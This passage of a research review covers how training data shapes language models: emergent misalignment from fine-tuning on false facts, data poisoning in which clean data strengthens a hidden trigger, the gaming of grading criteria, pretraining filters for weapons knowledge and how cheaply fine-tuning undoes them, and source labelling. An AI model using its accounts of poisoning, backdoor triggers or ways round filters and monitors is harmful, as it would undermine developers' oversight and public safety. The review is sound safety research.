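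After fine-tuning on the instructed answers, every model asserted its false claim, but the models differed in how much they still believed the truth. A truth probe measured this belief as the gap between its scores for the true and the false statements. Models with larger gaps tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) on Betley's questions and 0.77 on a second set associated with the UK's AI Security Institute.

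The coherent story did less damage than the instruction on 11 of the 12 facts. On the twelfth, about mitochondria, the two did equal damage on the second set of questions. Most models trained on the story came to represent the false claim as true, so they had less to be inconsistent about. A model that fully accepts a falsehood, and so gives wrong answers on the belief tests described earlier and reasons from them, may therefore still behave better than one that only recites it.

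These high correlations come from only a dozen facts, and the 0.96 seems to leave out a fact about Pluto, whose model was more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict. The two kinds of answers also differ in wording. A classifier that only counted words told them apart 89 percent of the time, although its accuracy fell to 60 percent on a fact it hadn't seen. The phrasing of the instructed answers could therefore be affecting both the model's belief and its conduct. A better test would vary belief while keeping the fine-tuning answers the same.

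### What content screens miss

Developers often screen training data for harmful content, but this would not have caught the false facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested two screens on the data for seven of the facts. Llama Guard, a program that labels text as safe or unsafe, flagged at most 2.2 percent of the answers about any one fact, and a GPT-4o judge that rated harmfulness flagged at most 1.2 percent. The same screens flagged between 76 and 99 percent of openly bad medical and financial advice. Llama Guard's flags were partly due to the subject, since it also flagged almost half of a set of prudent financial advice.

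The screens worked as intended, since a false statement about a referendum or an ocean contains nothing harmful to find. A fact-checker would do better, but it couldn't tell which falsehoods would do the most damage. The researchers also tried a method that measures traits such as dishonesty from a model's activations as the model processes the data. It responded to the falsehoods but gave similar overall readings for the instructed answers and the less damaging stories.

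### Other explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a fine-tuned model gave worse answers to questions that were closer to its training data, and they reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They measured how similar each test question was to the training questions using the model's activations before fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and misconduct was −0.73. Format also mattered, since rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half even though the content stayed the same.

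When they instead told a model to be evil, the correlation between distance from the training data and misconduct averaged only −0.08, which they take as proof that fine-tuning does something different. But that average covers four models with correlations from −0.66 to +0.69, so it describes none of them well. Closeness to the training data helps predict where a model will misbehave, but it explains less well why training on wrong car advice should lead a model to suggest bank robbery. Both sets of results would fit a model that adopts a bad character mainly in settings that resemble its training data.

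Fine-tuning might also make a model forget its safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better behaved at the start tended to deteriorate more, as one would expect if they had more good behavior to forget. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some activation patterns become weaker in misaligned models, and that restoring them improves the models' conduct. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, since the same amount of training on correct answers does little harm. Wang and colleagues also produced strong misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning could be both strengthening a bad character and weakening the good one.

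Some researchers doubt the effect is as robust as early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two were clearly more misaligned in both training runs. Those two were among the largest, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, so the finding offers little reassurance about the large models companies deploy. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that scores for identical answers change substantially with the judge and the threshold. A figure such as 60 percent is therefore less reliable than a comparison between models scored by the same judge.

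### Remedies and what they hide

Fine-tuning on good examples may reverse misalignment less than it appears to. Wang and colleagues brought the insecure-code model's misalignment down to almost zero with just 120 examples of secure code, but Rao and colleagues found that such quick recoveries largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers.

Stopping training early can help, because models often learn the task before their conduct deteriorates. In five of the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment, they could have avoided it by stopping early, with at least 90 percent of the task learned. To know when to stop, a developer has to test the model's conduct repeatedly during training, with questions that would reveal the problem.

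Those questions are hard to find. Dubiński and colleagues tested models trained on a mix of good and bad data, or with prompts that made the bad answers acceptable. The models did well on the standard questions but worse on questions that resembled the training data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions resembling the training data |
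|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | 0 | 8.7 (bored on a fishing trip) |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | under 0.4 | 22.3 (answer in a code template) |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | near 0 | 0.4 (answer in a code template) |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0 | 7.1 (question framed as class material) |

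The third row is encouraging because the rate is only 0.4 percent even with the cue. The fourth row shows a limit to the original finding that insecure code is safe to train on when the request for it is legitimate.

In a related remedy, inoculation prompting, the training examples include an instruction to produce the bad behaviour. The behaviour is then evidence of obedience rather than bad character. But the instruction can later trigger misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on confidently wrong trivia answers, with an instruction to answer trivia wrongly. When GPT-4.1 received the instruction again, 21.6 percent of its replies to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had learned from another model's wrong answers, and 11.6 percent if it had learned from its own.

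### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can even make a hidden effect appear. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 970 examples of an assistant gaming the criteria used to grade its work. Each example included an instruction telling the assistant that its only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3 percent before training. Replacing four fifths of the examples with the original model's own answers to similar tasks, given under an ordinary instruction, raised the rate under the grading instruction to 15.7 percent. Under the ordinary instruction, the rate was only 4.5 percent.

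Their explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples always sees the task and the trigger together. It can't tell which of them goes with the bad behaviour, and linking the behaviour to the task requires a smaller change. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. In a simplified statistical model, the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

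L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly the original model resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3 percent without clean data and 76 percent with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3 percent.

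In a matching experiment, a model instructed to speak German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers with no German words in them for a user called Michael. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, it answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time. The researchers chose the formula's constants for illustration, so the closeness of its 76 percent to the measured 72 percent is not evidence for the formula, but the formula explains why the kind of clean data matters. In the grading experiment, replacing the similar tasks with school mathematics problems left misalignment at 6.0 percent.

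The effect also appeared in a small program that recognizes handwritten digits. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits to a training set with 500 poisoned ones raised the rate of a planted error on marked digits of other kinds from 9.8 to 60.5 percent. Clarke and colleagues otherwise tested only two small language models, and they did not test pretraining. Still, their results mean a developer can't show that a suspicious batch of data is safe by training a model on that batch alone.

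### From fine-tuning to pretraining

None of these experiments shows that the ordinary errors in a pretraining corpus make a model misaligned. If the explanation based on characters is right, such errors should do much less damage in pretraining than in fine-tuning, because a false claim in a forum post is evidence about the person who wrote it. The false answers in these experiments came from the assistant, and they were also highly concentrated. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared only once about a quarter of the health answers were wrong, or three quarters of the code was insecure. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test synthetic document fine-tuning, which would be closer to pretraining because the false claims don't come from the assistant.

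Pretraining could still affect how far misalignment from later fine-tuning spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this with artificial tasks, each of which had a normal and a "misaligned" version. Pretraining on a larger share of misaligned versions made little difference to how far misalignment spread from an easy task after fine-tuning. For a harder task, the change in other tasks, as a fraction of the change in the task itself, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 with a larger share. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, four language models pretrained on different selections of text about AI all became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful data, and no selection gave consistent protection.

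The most immediate risk may come from knowledge updates, in which developers fine-tune a finished model on facts that have changed. A model can represent a true update as false if its training corpus contradicts it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained their models on false claims and excluded recent events about which the original model held no belief, so nobody yet knows whether true updates cause the same harm. Developers can check whether an updated model both states the new fact and represents it as true, and can repeat the conduct tests with questions that resemble the update.

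## Removing material from training data as a safety measure

If false or dangerous text can harm a model, developers can try to remove it before training. The case for filtering a corpus in this way depends on five premises:

1. Software can recognize the unwanted material among hundreds of millions of documents.
2. A model that never sees the material won't acquire the ability it teaches.
3. Nobody can cheaply restore the ability afterwards.
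4. The model loses little useful knowledge along with it.
5. Developers will actually filter their corpora.

"Unwanted" text can be false, or it can be true but dangerous. A developer might remove a recipe that wrongly bakes cakes at 450°F to make a model more accurate, or remove working instructions for a chemical weapon to keep the model from learning them. Most of the safety evidence concerns text that is true but dangerous. That evidence could support all five premises for weapons knowledge without showing whether anyone can filter out falsehoods.

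### Finding dangerous text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep a model from learning about biological threats. The filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92 percent of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the corpus. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, then estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the filter dropped those that scored above a threshold. This second stage took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train a model, because the word search had already cleared most documents. The filter screened more than 400 million documents, according to a blog post by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that co-led the work.

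For most of the corpus, the researchers used the blocklist alone and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, 8.4 percent of the total. They compared the two versions of the filter on the text for the last part of training. The blocklist alone removed 9.4 percent of those documents. Adding the classifier as a second stage reduced this to 5.0 percent, because it judged almost half of the documents caught by the blocklist to be harmless.

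A classifier that does well in tests can still make a poor filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate one used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the researchers tried it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. A model trained on the data filtered this way showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the classifier test was misleading because it used AI-written documents, which may differ from real web pages.

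Harmless documents can also contain dangerous passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from short quotations in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. Such a filter could remove a remark about salmonella from an article about greenhouse farming and keep the rest. The training software then skips the flagged tokens when it adjusts the model's parameters. It can also replace them with a placeholder, so that the model never processes them.

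Rathi and Radford's classifier disagreed with the reference labels about 11 percent of the time, and flipping more labels at random quickly made the filter much less effective. They argue that a developer can compensate for a weak classifier by lowering its threshold to remove nearly everything suspicious, then training a larger model that can learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text. In models of up to 521 million parameters, lower thresholds improved the trade-off between removing harmful knowledge and keeping the rest, but performance on other subjects also fell. Filtering with noisy labels therefore works only if the developer accepts some loss on those subjects or pays for more training.

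### What filtered models fail to learn

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and tested them on harmless biology questions related to biological threats. The standard version of this test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, and the unfiltered model had been trained only until it passed 50 percent. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

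Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their filter cut accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would score 25. As a share of what the unfiltered model knew beyond guessing, the reduction was

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33,

so two thirds of this knowledge remained. The unfiltered model knew little to begin with, which makes the result hard to extend to a stronger one.

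Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by how much less training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, it would need 7,000 times less if they had removed tokens and about 30 times less if they had removed whole documents. Developers usually increase a model's size and the amount of text together, so a 7,000-fold reduction corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, trained on 84 times less text (84 × 84 ≈ 7,000). The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 21 million parameters.

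The slowdown increased with model size across the tested range of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The exact figure of 7,000 is less certain because it seems to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model trained. By the same rule, that model needed only about 900 times less computation than the largest. Other tests support the general finding. After token filtering, the largest models scored near chance on two medical exams.

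Removing true text can make a model produce falsehoods. When asked about medicine, one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another listed cancer and heart disease among the causes of dry lips. Developers can try to prevent this by training the model to refuse questions about the removed material. After this training, models trained with the medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Models trained with whole documents removed did not learn to separate the two kinds of request well, and refused many ordinary ones too.

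### Restoring the missing knowledge

Filtering training data matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can remove the filters on such a model's answers and use fine-tuning to undo its training to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on text about the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They reported that the models still resisted relearning the subject, with more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after pretraining.

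The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05 percent of the models' pretraining data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the safeguard for less than 100 dollars in computation. O'Brien and colleagues expected the text to be the main obstacle. Their own fairly harmless dataset and test cost over 200,000 dollars to make, and they expect a truly dangerous dataset to be harder to produce. Nobody has measured how much harder, or how good such a dataset would have to be.

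Maiwald and colleagues studied models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The removed data are much easier to obtain in this case because the sequences came from a public database.

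The two studies disagree about the effect of scale. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training to restore the ability. Rathi and Radford found that this share shrank with size, though their filtered models still resisted relearning better than models treated with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that removing information can't by itself guarantee slow relearning, so they question how much of the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* came from filtering. *DETER* (2026) explores whether developers could use the removed text to make a model harder to retrain, instead of discarding it.

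A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and reason about them. The harm is limited because anyone who can supply the right text already has the information, but a model that can search the web might find and combine sources that its user could not. A post-training method that disrupts a model's activations when it processes harmful text did prevent models from using the supplied abstracts to answer. None of the safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

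O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write false versions of the documents from their fine-tuning attacks, and added these to the text for the last part of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and in many cases the models did better on the test after training on the false documents. The researchers think the documents may have taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess well. They also suspect that rewriting each document separately failed to produce a coherent false belief. That would fit the experiments on implanted beliefs, which used consistent documents, since separate rewrites are closer to scattered error.

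### The cost to useful knowledge

The same biology can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. None of the experiments found a large loss of general ability, but their tests mostly covered school and university subjects, and filtering could do more damage to a model's ability to help with advanced research. Token filtering slightly reduced ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but by less than document filtering did when both removed the same amount of medical knowledge.

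A broad filter is more likely to work, but it also removes more material that people need. Rathi and Radford got their large effect by removing all of medicine, which no developer of a general assistant would want to do. A filter for weapons alone would leave most of chemistry and biology in the corpus, including many facts from which a capable model could work out what was removed. The test scores in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that dangerous knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge to some extent, at least in a small model answering factual questions.

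Anthropic has called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. It has also worked on confining dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that developers can remove, so that one training run could produce versions with and without that knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company using filtering could also offer two versions, by releasing the filtered model to the public and then training a copy on the removed text for trusted users such as biologists. This works only if the knowledge is fairly easy to restore for a company that has the text, and hard to restore for an attacker who doesn't.

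### Whether capable models can infer what is missing

A sufficiently capable model might work out the dangerous knowledge removed from a corpus from what remains, since humans worked it all out once. In the experiment with simulated experts, a model did a simple form of this by combining two facts when no single source contained both. O'Brien, who led the filtering work in *Deep Ignorance*, has since written that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and expects even strict filters to stop working once models become capable enough.

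The experiments so far show the opposite trend, with filtering becoming more effective as models grew. But these models were far too small to reason their way to new results in biology. Rathi and Radford think the trend could reverse, because very capable models might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples a filter misses or from a web search. They argue that such a model would have to reason at length about the subject, giving a program that monitors its reasoning more opportunities to stop it. This works only if the model writes out its reasoning and a monitor is in place, and a person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer doesn't have to install one.

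The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. For example, *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image models still produced some unsafe images after researchers had removed every training image that any of their classifiers flagged. With real photographs instead of synthetic images, the rate was 23.1 percent. The models may have combined harmless elements into something unsafe, although the classifiers could also have all missed the same unsafe images. Later fine-tuning on safe images alone raised the rate further.

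### Why falsehood is harder to filter

A small program can identify a document about virology by its vocabulary, but it can't detect that a document puts Wichita two degrees too far west, because the false document uses the same words as a true one. A filter for falsehoods needs the right answer, or at least a good source for it. Safety screens for harmful content miss such errors, as the tests with a false referendum result showed.

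A filter can make a false belief more common if it misjudges which documents are false. Suppose again that 70 documents name Sydney as Australia's capital and 30 name Canberra. A filter that removes 90 percent of the false documents and 10 percent of the true ones leaves 7 for Sydney and 27 for Canberra, so the false answer's share falls from 70 to about 21 percent. But a filter that treats the majority view as true would remove 90 percent of the Canberra documents and 10 percent of the Sydney ones. That leaves 63 for Sydney and 3 for Canberra, and the false answer's share rises to about 95 percent. A filter built by the scholars of 1633 could have removed Galileo's books in the same way.

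Filtering out false material gets harder as models improve. Rathi and Radford used labels from AI systems much more capable than the models they were training, and they note that such labels will be harder to get for developers of the largest models. This matters less when filtering by topic. A filter can identify a virology paper without being good at virology, but to catch a subtle mistake in the paper, it may need to be more capable in the subject than the model being trained.

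Developers could still remove many falsehoods that other people have already identified. Journals publish retraction notices, and the EU publishes corrections to its laws, though most of those corrections were missing from the legal dataset that Gracia checked. Developers can match a corpus against such lists without judging what is true, but the lists cover only a small part of what is false.

### Whose judgement the filter applies

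Whoever builds a filter decides what the model may learn, and the model's users can't easily see what is missing. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that methods developed for safety also allow the targeted suppression of information. A government could remove accounts of a massacre with the same software that removes weapons research. The paper adds that a filtered public dataset can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. Ordinary filters can also be biased. One widely used method drops pages containing words from a list of obscenities, which can remove health guides and discussions of abuse along with pornography.

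An unfiltered corpus isn't neutral either. It over-represents people who publish a lot, and a government can shape it by producing and suppressing text, as the research on Chinese state media showed. So the objection applies more to secret filtering than to filtering itself. Outsiders can judge a filter if developers publish its rules and figures on what it removed. O'Brien and colleagues published these along with their code and models, but withheld the removed text because of the risk of misuse, which shows that safety can limit how open a developer can be.

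### When toxic text helps

Removing bad text can also make a model harder to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a cleaned web corpus plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language. The posts made up 0 to 25 percent of the data, and the amount of clean text stayed the same. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

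Steering was the most effective method. It changes a model's activations while the model writes. As with a truth probe, researchers first find a direction in the activations that distinguishes toxic from harmless text. They then push the activations away from the toxic side. The table compares models trained without 4chan posts to models whose training data was 10 percent 4chan posts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

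| Correction | Toxicity, clean corpus | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean corpus | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

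Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With every correction it was less toxic than the clean model, although fine-tuning on good answers made very little difference. Weak steering gave the clearest benefit because it hardly affected the model's other predictions. Strong steering almost eliminated toxicity but raised perplexity by more than 80 percent. The benefit was greatest when 4chan made up around 10 percent of the training data, and declined above that.

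Li and colleagues attribute this to how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has separate directions for, so a rare concept may share its direction with unrelated ones. Steering away from it then disturbs the others. A model trained on many toxic posts represents toxicity more distinctly, so researchers can suppress it with less damage. A toy experiment and probes on the larger models both support this explanation.

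The two studies tried to prevent different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon, and that only a few documents contain them. A model can be rude without special knowledge, since the words also appear in harmless text. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions because this only required recognizing that a subject was unfamiliar. These models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, so this approach wouldn't support different rules for different parts of a removed subject.

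False claims resemble both. A particular falsehood, such as a wrong date for a medieval monk, may come from a few documents, and removing them should prevent the model from learning it. Recognizing misinformation in general is more like recognizing toxicity, and a model that has never read a conspiracy theory may be worse at spotting one. Li and colleagues didn't test false claims, so this is only an analogy. Their results still give developers a reason to test a filter together with the post-training they plan to use, because the 4chan posts would have looked purely harmful if judged only by the base model's scores.

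### What laboratories filter

Several large developers say they filter pretraining data for safety. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), says the company removed harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. O'Brien and colleagues list similar statements by Google, Meta and Anthropic. They add that none of the companies explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that companies keep such details secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

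Newer models are not always filtered more ambitiously. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection filtered out personal data and sexual content but left filters for specific kinds of harm to future work. Developers of biological models have gone further in one respect, by excluding viral data. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, which learns from DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The developers of the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins.

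Running a filter costs little. O'Brien and colleagues ran theirs on 80 chips for about a day and a half (2,900 chip-hours), which would cost roughly $12,000 at the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues use. Testing whether a filter works is much more expensive, because it requires training at least two models from scratch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such experiments as potentially expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

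Even if most developers filter carefully, an attacker needs only one capable open-weight model whose developer didn't. A company that filters reduces the risk from its own models, but the risk to the public depends on the least careful developer of a capable model. Companies have a stronger incentive to filter out false text, because they benefit directly when their own models make fewer mistakes.

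### Rules in the European Union and China

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires training data for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's purpose. The words "to the best extent possible" mean that developers must do what they can to avoid errors, but the Act sets no maximum error rate. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could harm people and identify gaps that could prevent compliance.

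Under the 2024 text, Article 10 was to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states then backed moving the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The article doesn't cover a general-purpose model just because people might use it for something important. Developers of such models have separate duties, which have applied to new models since August 2025 and include publishing a summary of the training content.

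China's rules cover public generative AI services more directly. The government's interim measures, in force since August 2023, require providers to take effective steps to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data. The measures set no numerical standards, but a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 does. It requires a provider to assess a source before collecting data from it, and bars the provider from using the source if more than 5 percent of its content is unlawful or harmful. The provider must check again after collection. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since November 2025 and keeps the 5 percent limit.

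The limit applies to each source, and providers must also filter whatever they collect. The 2024 document requires people to check at least 4,000 items chosen at random from the whole corpus, and at least 96 percent of those items must pass. This can detect a corpus full of prohibited material but not a small attack. In the experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. If that many were hidden among 400 million documents, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 1 in 400 chance of including any of them.

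Unlawful and harmful content includes calls to overthrow the socialist system, violence, pornography and some kinds of false information. A provider might therefore have to reject a source for accurate political reporting. The 5 percent test would not exclude a source that gave the wrong location for Wichita on every page.

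## Labelling, rewriting and adding training data

When developers delete an unreliable document, the model also loses anything useful in it, including a chance to learn what a false claim looks like. Developers can instead keep the document and label it, have a model rewrite it, or add other text to counteract it. Labelling requires the least knowledge, because developers can record where each sentence came from without checking whether it is true.

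### Learning which sources to trust

Developers often reduce web pages to plain text before pretraining, which removes the web address. Suppose again that 70 of 100 documents name Sydney as Australia's capital. This time, 65 of those 70 are among 70 forum posts, and the other 5 are among 30 encyclopaedia entries. A model that can't tell the two kinds of document apart does best by giving Sydney a probability of 70 percent every time, for an average penalty of about 0.61. If every document starts with its web address, the model can give Sydney 93 percent on the forum and 17 percent in the encyclopaedia, and the average penalty falls to about 0.32. Prediction therefore rewards a model for learning what each source tends to say, but not for learning which source is right, so someone still has to ask for the encyclopaedia's answer.

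*MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping source information, such as the web address, with news text during pretraining. The web address probably helped most, since it often shows the country and the outlet. The tests used questions whose correct answer depends on the country, so they don't show that labels help a model tell true from false. *MAPLE* suggests that publication dates could similarly help with questions whose answer changes over time, such as who is president.

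Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model learns more from a source that has proved reliable. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about famous people, replacing each name with a random string. Separate statements said which string stood for whom, and each carried one of two tags. Statements with the first tag were always right, and those with the second were always wrong. For example, if a statement with the first tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz fitted Cleopatra.

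In a second round, the model was given only new statements, with no questions to show whether they were right. It still answered later questions better when the new statement had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but grew with model size. A classifier could not identify from the model's activations which tag had introduced a string, so the model probably doesn't recall the source when it answers. The tag seems to affect how much the model learns from a statement. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers a source's reliability because that would explain the answers it has seen.

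This kind of trust can also spread errors. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the tags correct only 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed the good source's rare false statements more than the bad source's rare true ones. For reasons that remain unexplained, when asked directly whom a string stood for, the model did better on statements with a new tag than on those with the reliable one.

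Ordinary text has no such tags, but models can use its style in a similar way. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that when training texts conflict, models favour formal texts and texts with fewer spelling errors, and that larger models show this preference more strongly. They could create or reverse such preferences by changing how often texts with a given feature agreed with the majority. A model therefore seems to learn which kinds of text agree with the rest of the corpus. Such agreement is usually a good sign of accuracy, but it would count against a correct minority view, such as Galileo's in 1633.

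This seems to conflict with the finding that famous experts made implanted claims no more convincing. But all the documents in that experiment agreed with each other, so the model did not have to choose between competing accounts. Slocum and colleagues also found that replacing technical language with everyday language somewhat weakened belief on some tests, which fits a preference for formal text.

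Models also judge sources poorly when the source appears in the prompt. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that bigger and newer models are better at recognizing true claims but no better at weighing sources. How much a model changed its answer barely correlated with the source's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). When the models rated each source before answering, the changes correlated fairly well with their own ratings (0.46) but still barely with actual reliability (0.09). Much of the problem was therefore inaccurate ratings. It was reasonable for the models to give reliability somewhat less weight, because a user was reporting what the source had said and could have misquoted it.

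Telling a model which source to ignore doesn't fully solve this. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarize two sources but disregard the unreliable one. In one comparison, the unreliable source still influenced 24 percent of the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43 percent of those by Llama 3.3 70B, both now old models. Trust in familiar names is another problem. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that process both images and text have learned to treat some news outlets as more credible than others, and warns that someone could exploit this to make false content more convincing.

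### Claims marked as false

A label can also mark a document as false. Slocum and colleagues tested this by adding warnings to the documents they used to implant false claims. One warning said that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer one also listed the false parts, and another called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened belief in the boldest claims, such as the cube law of gravity, but made little or no difference to the more plausible ones. Yet when asked whether such a document was trustworthy, the model noticed the warning and recognized that the document was false.

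Only one approach kept the model from believing any of the claims. The researchers fine-tuned it on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of claims, labelled as false, were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents worked less well. Slocum and colleagues think the model learned the claims as part of a role, without changing its usual beliefs.

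The warnings may have failed because they didn't help the model predict anything. Every document about a claim carried the same warning and then asserted the claim, and no other text showed that the claim was wrong. But in the experiment with tags, a model could answer the training questions better by distinguishing the two sources.

Models can learn to use a label very well when it helps with prediction, even if it leads them to accept falsehoods. Sutradhar and Roger trained models on documents about many false claims, stating each claim in a special "facts" field in the prompt. They then tested the models with new false claims in the field. Before this training, the model acted on a claim without attributing it to the prompt in 9 percent of answers to simple questions. This rose to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after 10,000.

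A developer who only adds a warning to an archive of propaganda therefore can't assume that a model will disbelieve the propaganda. Warnings might work better in pretraining, where other documents contradict the propaganda and give the model a reason to use the warnings. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned each model on thousands of documents about one claim, so their experiments don't show whether this is true.

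### Safety labels throughout a corpus

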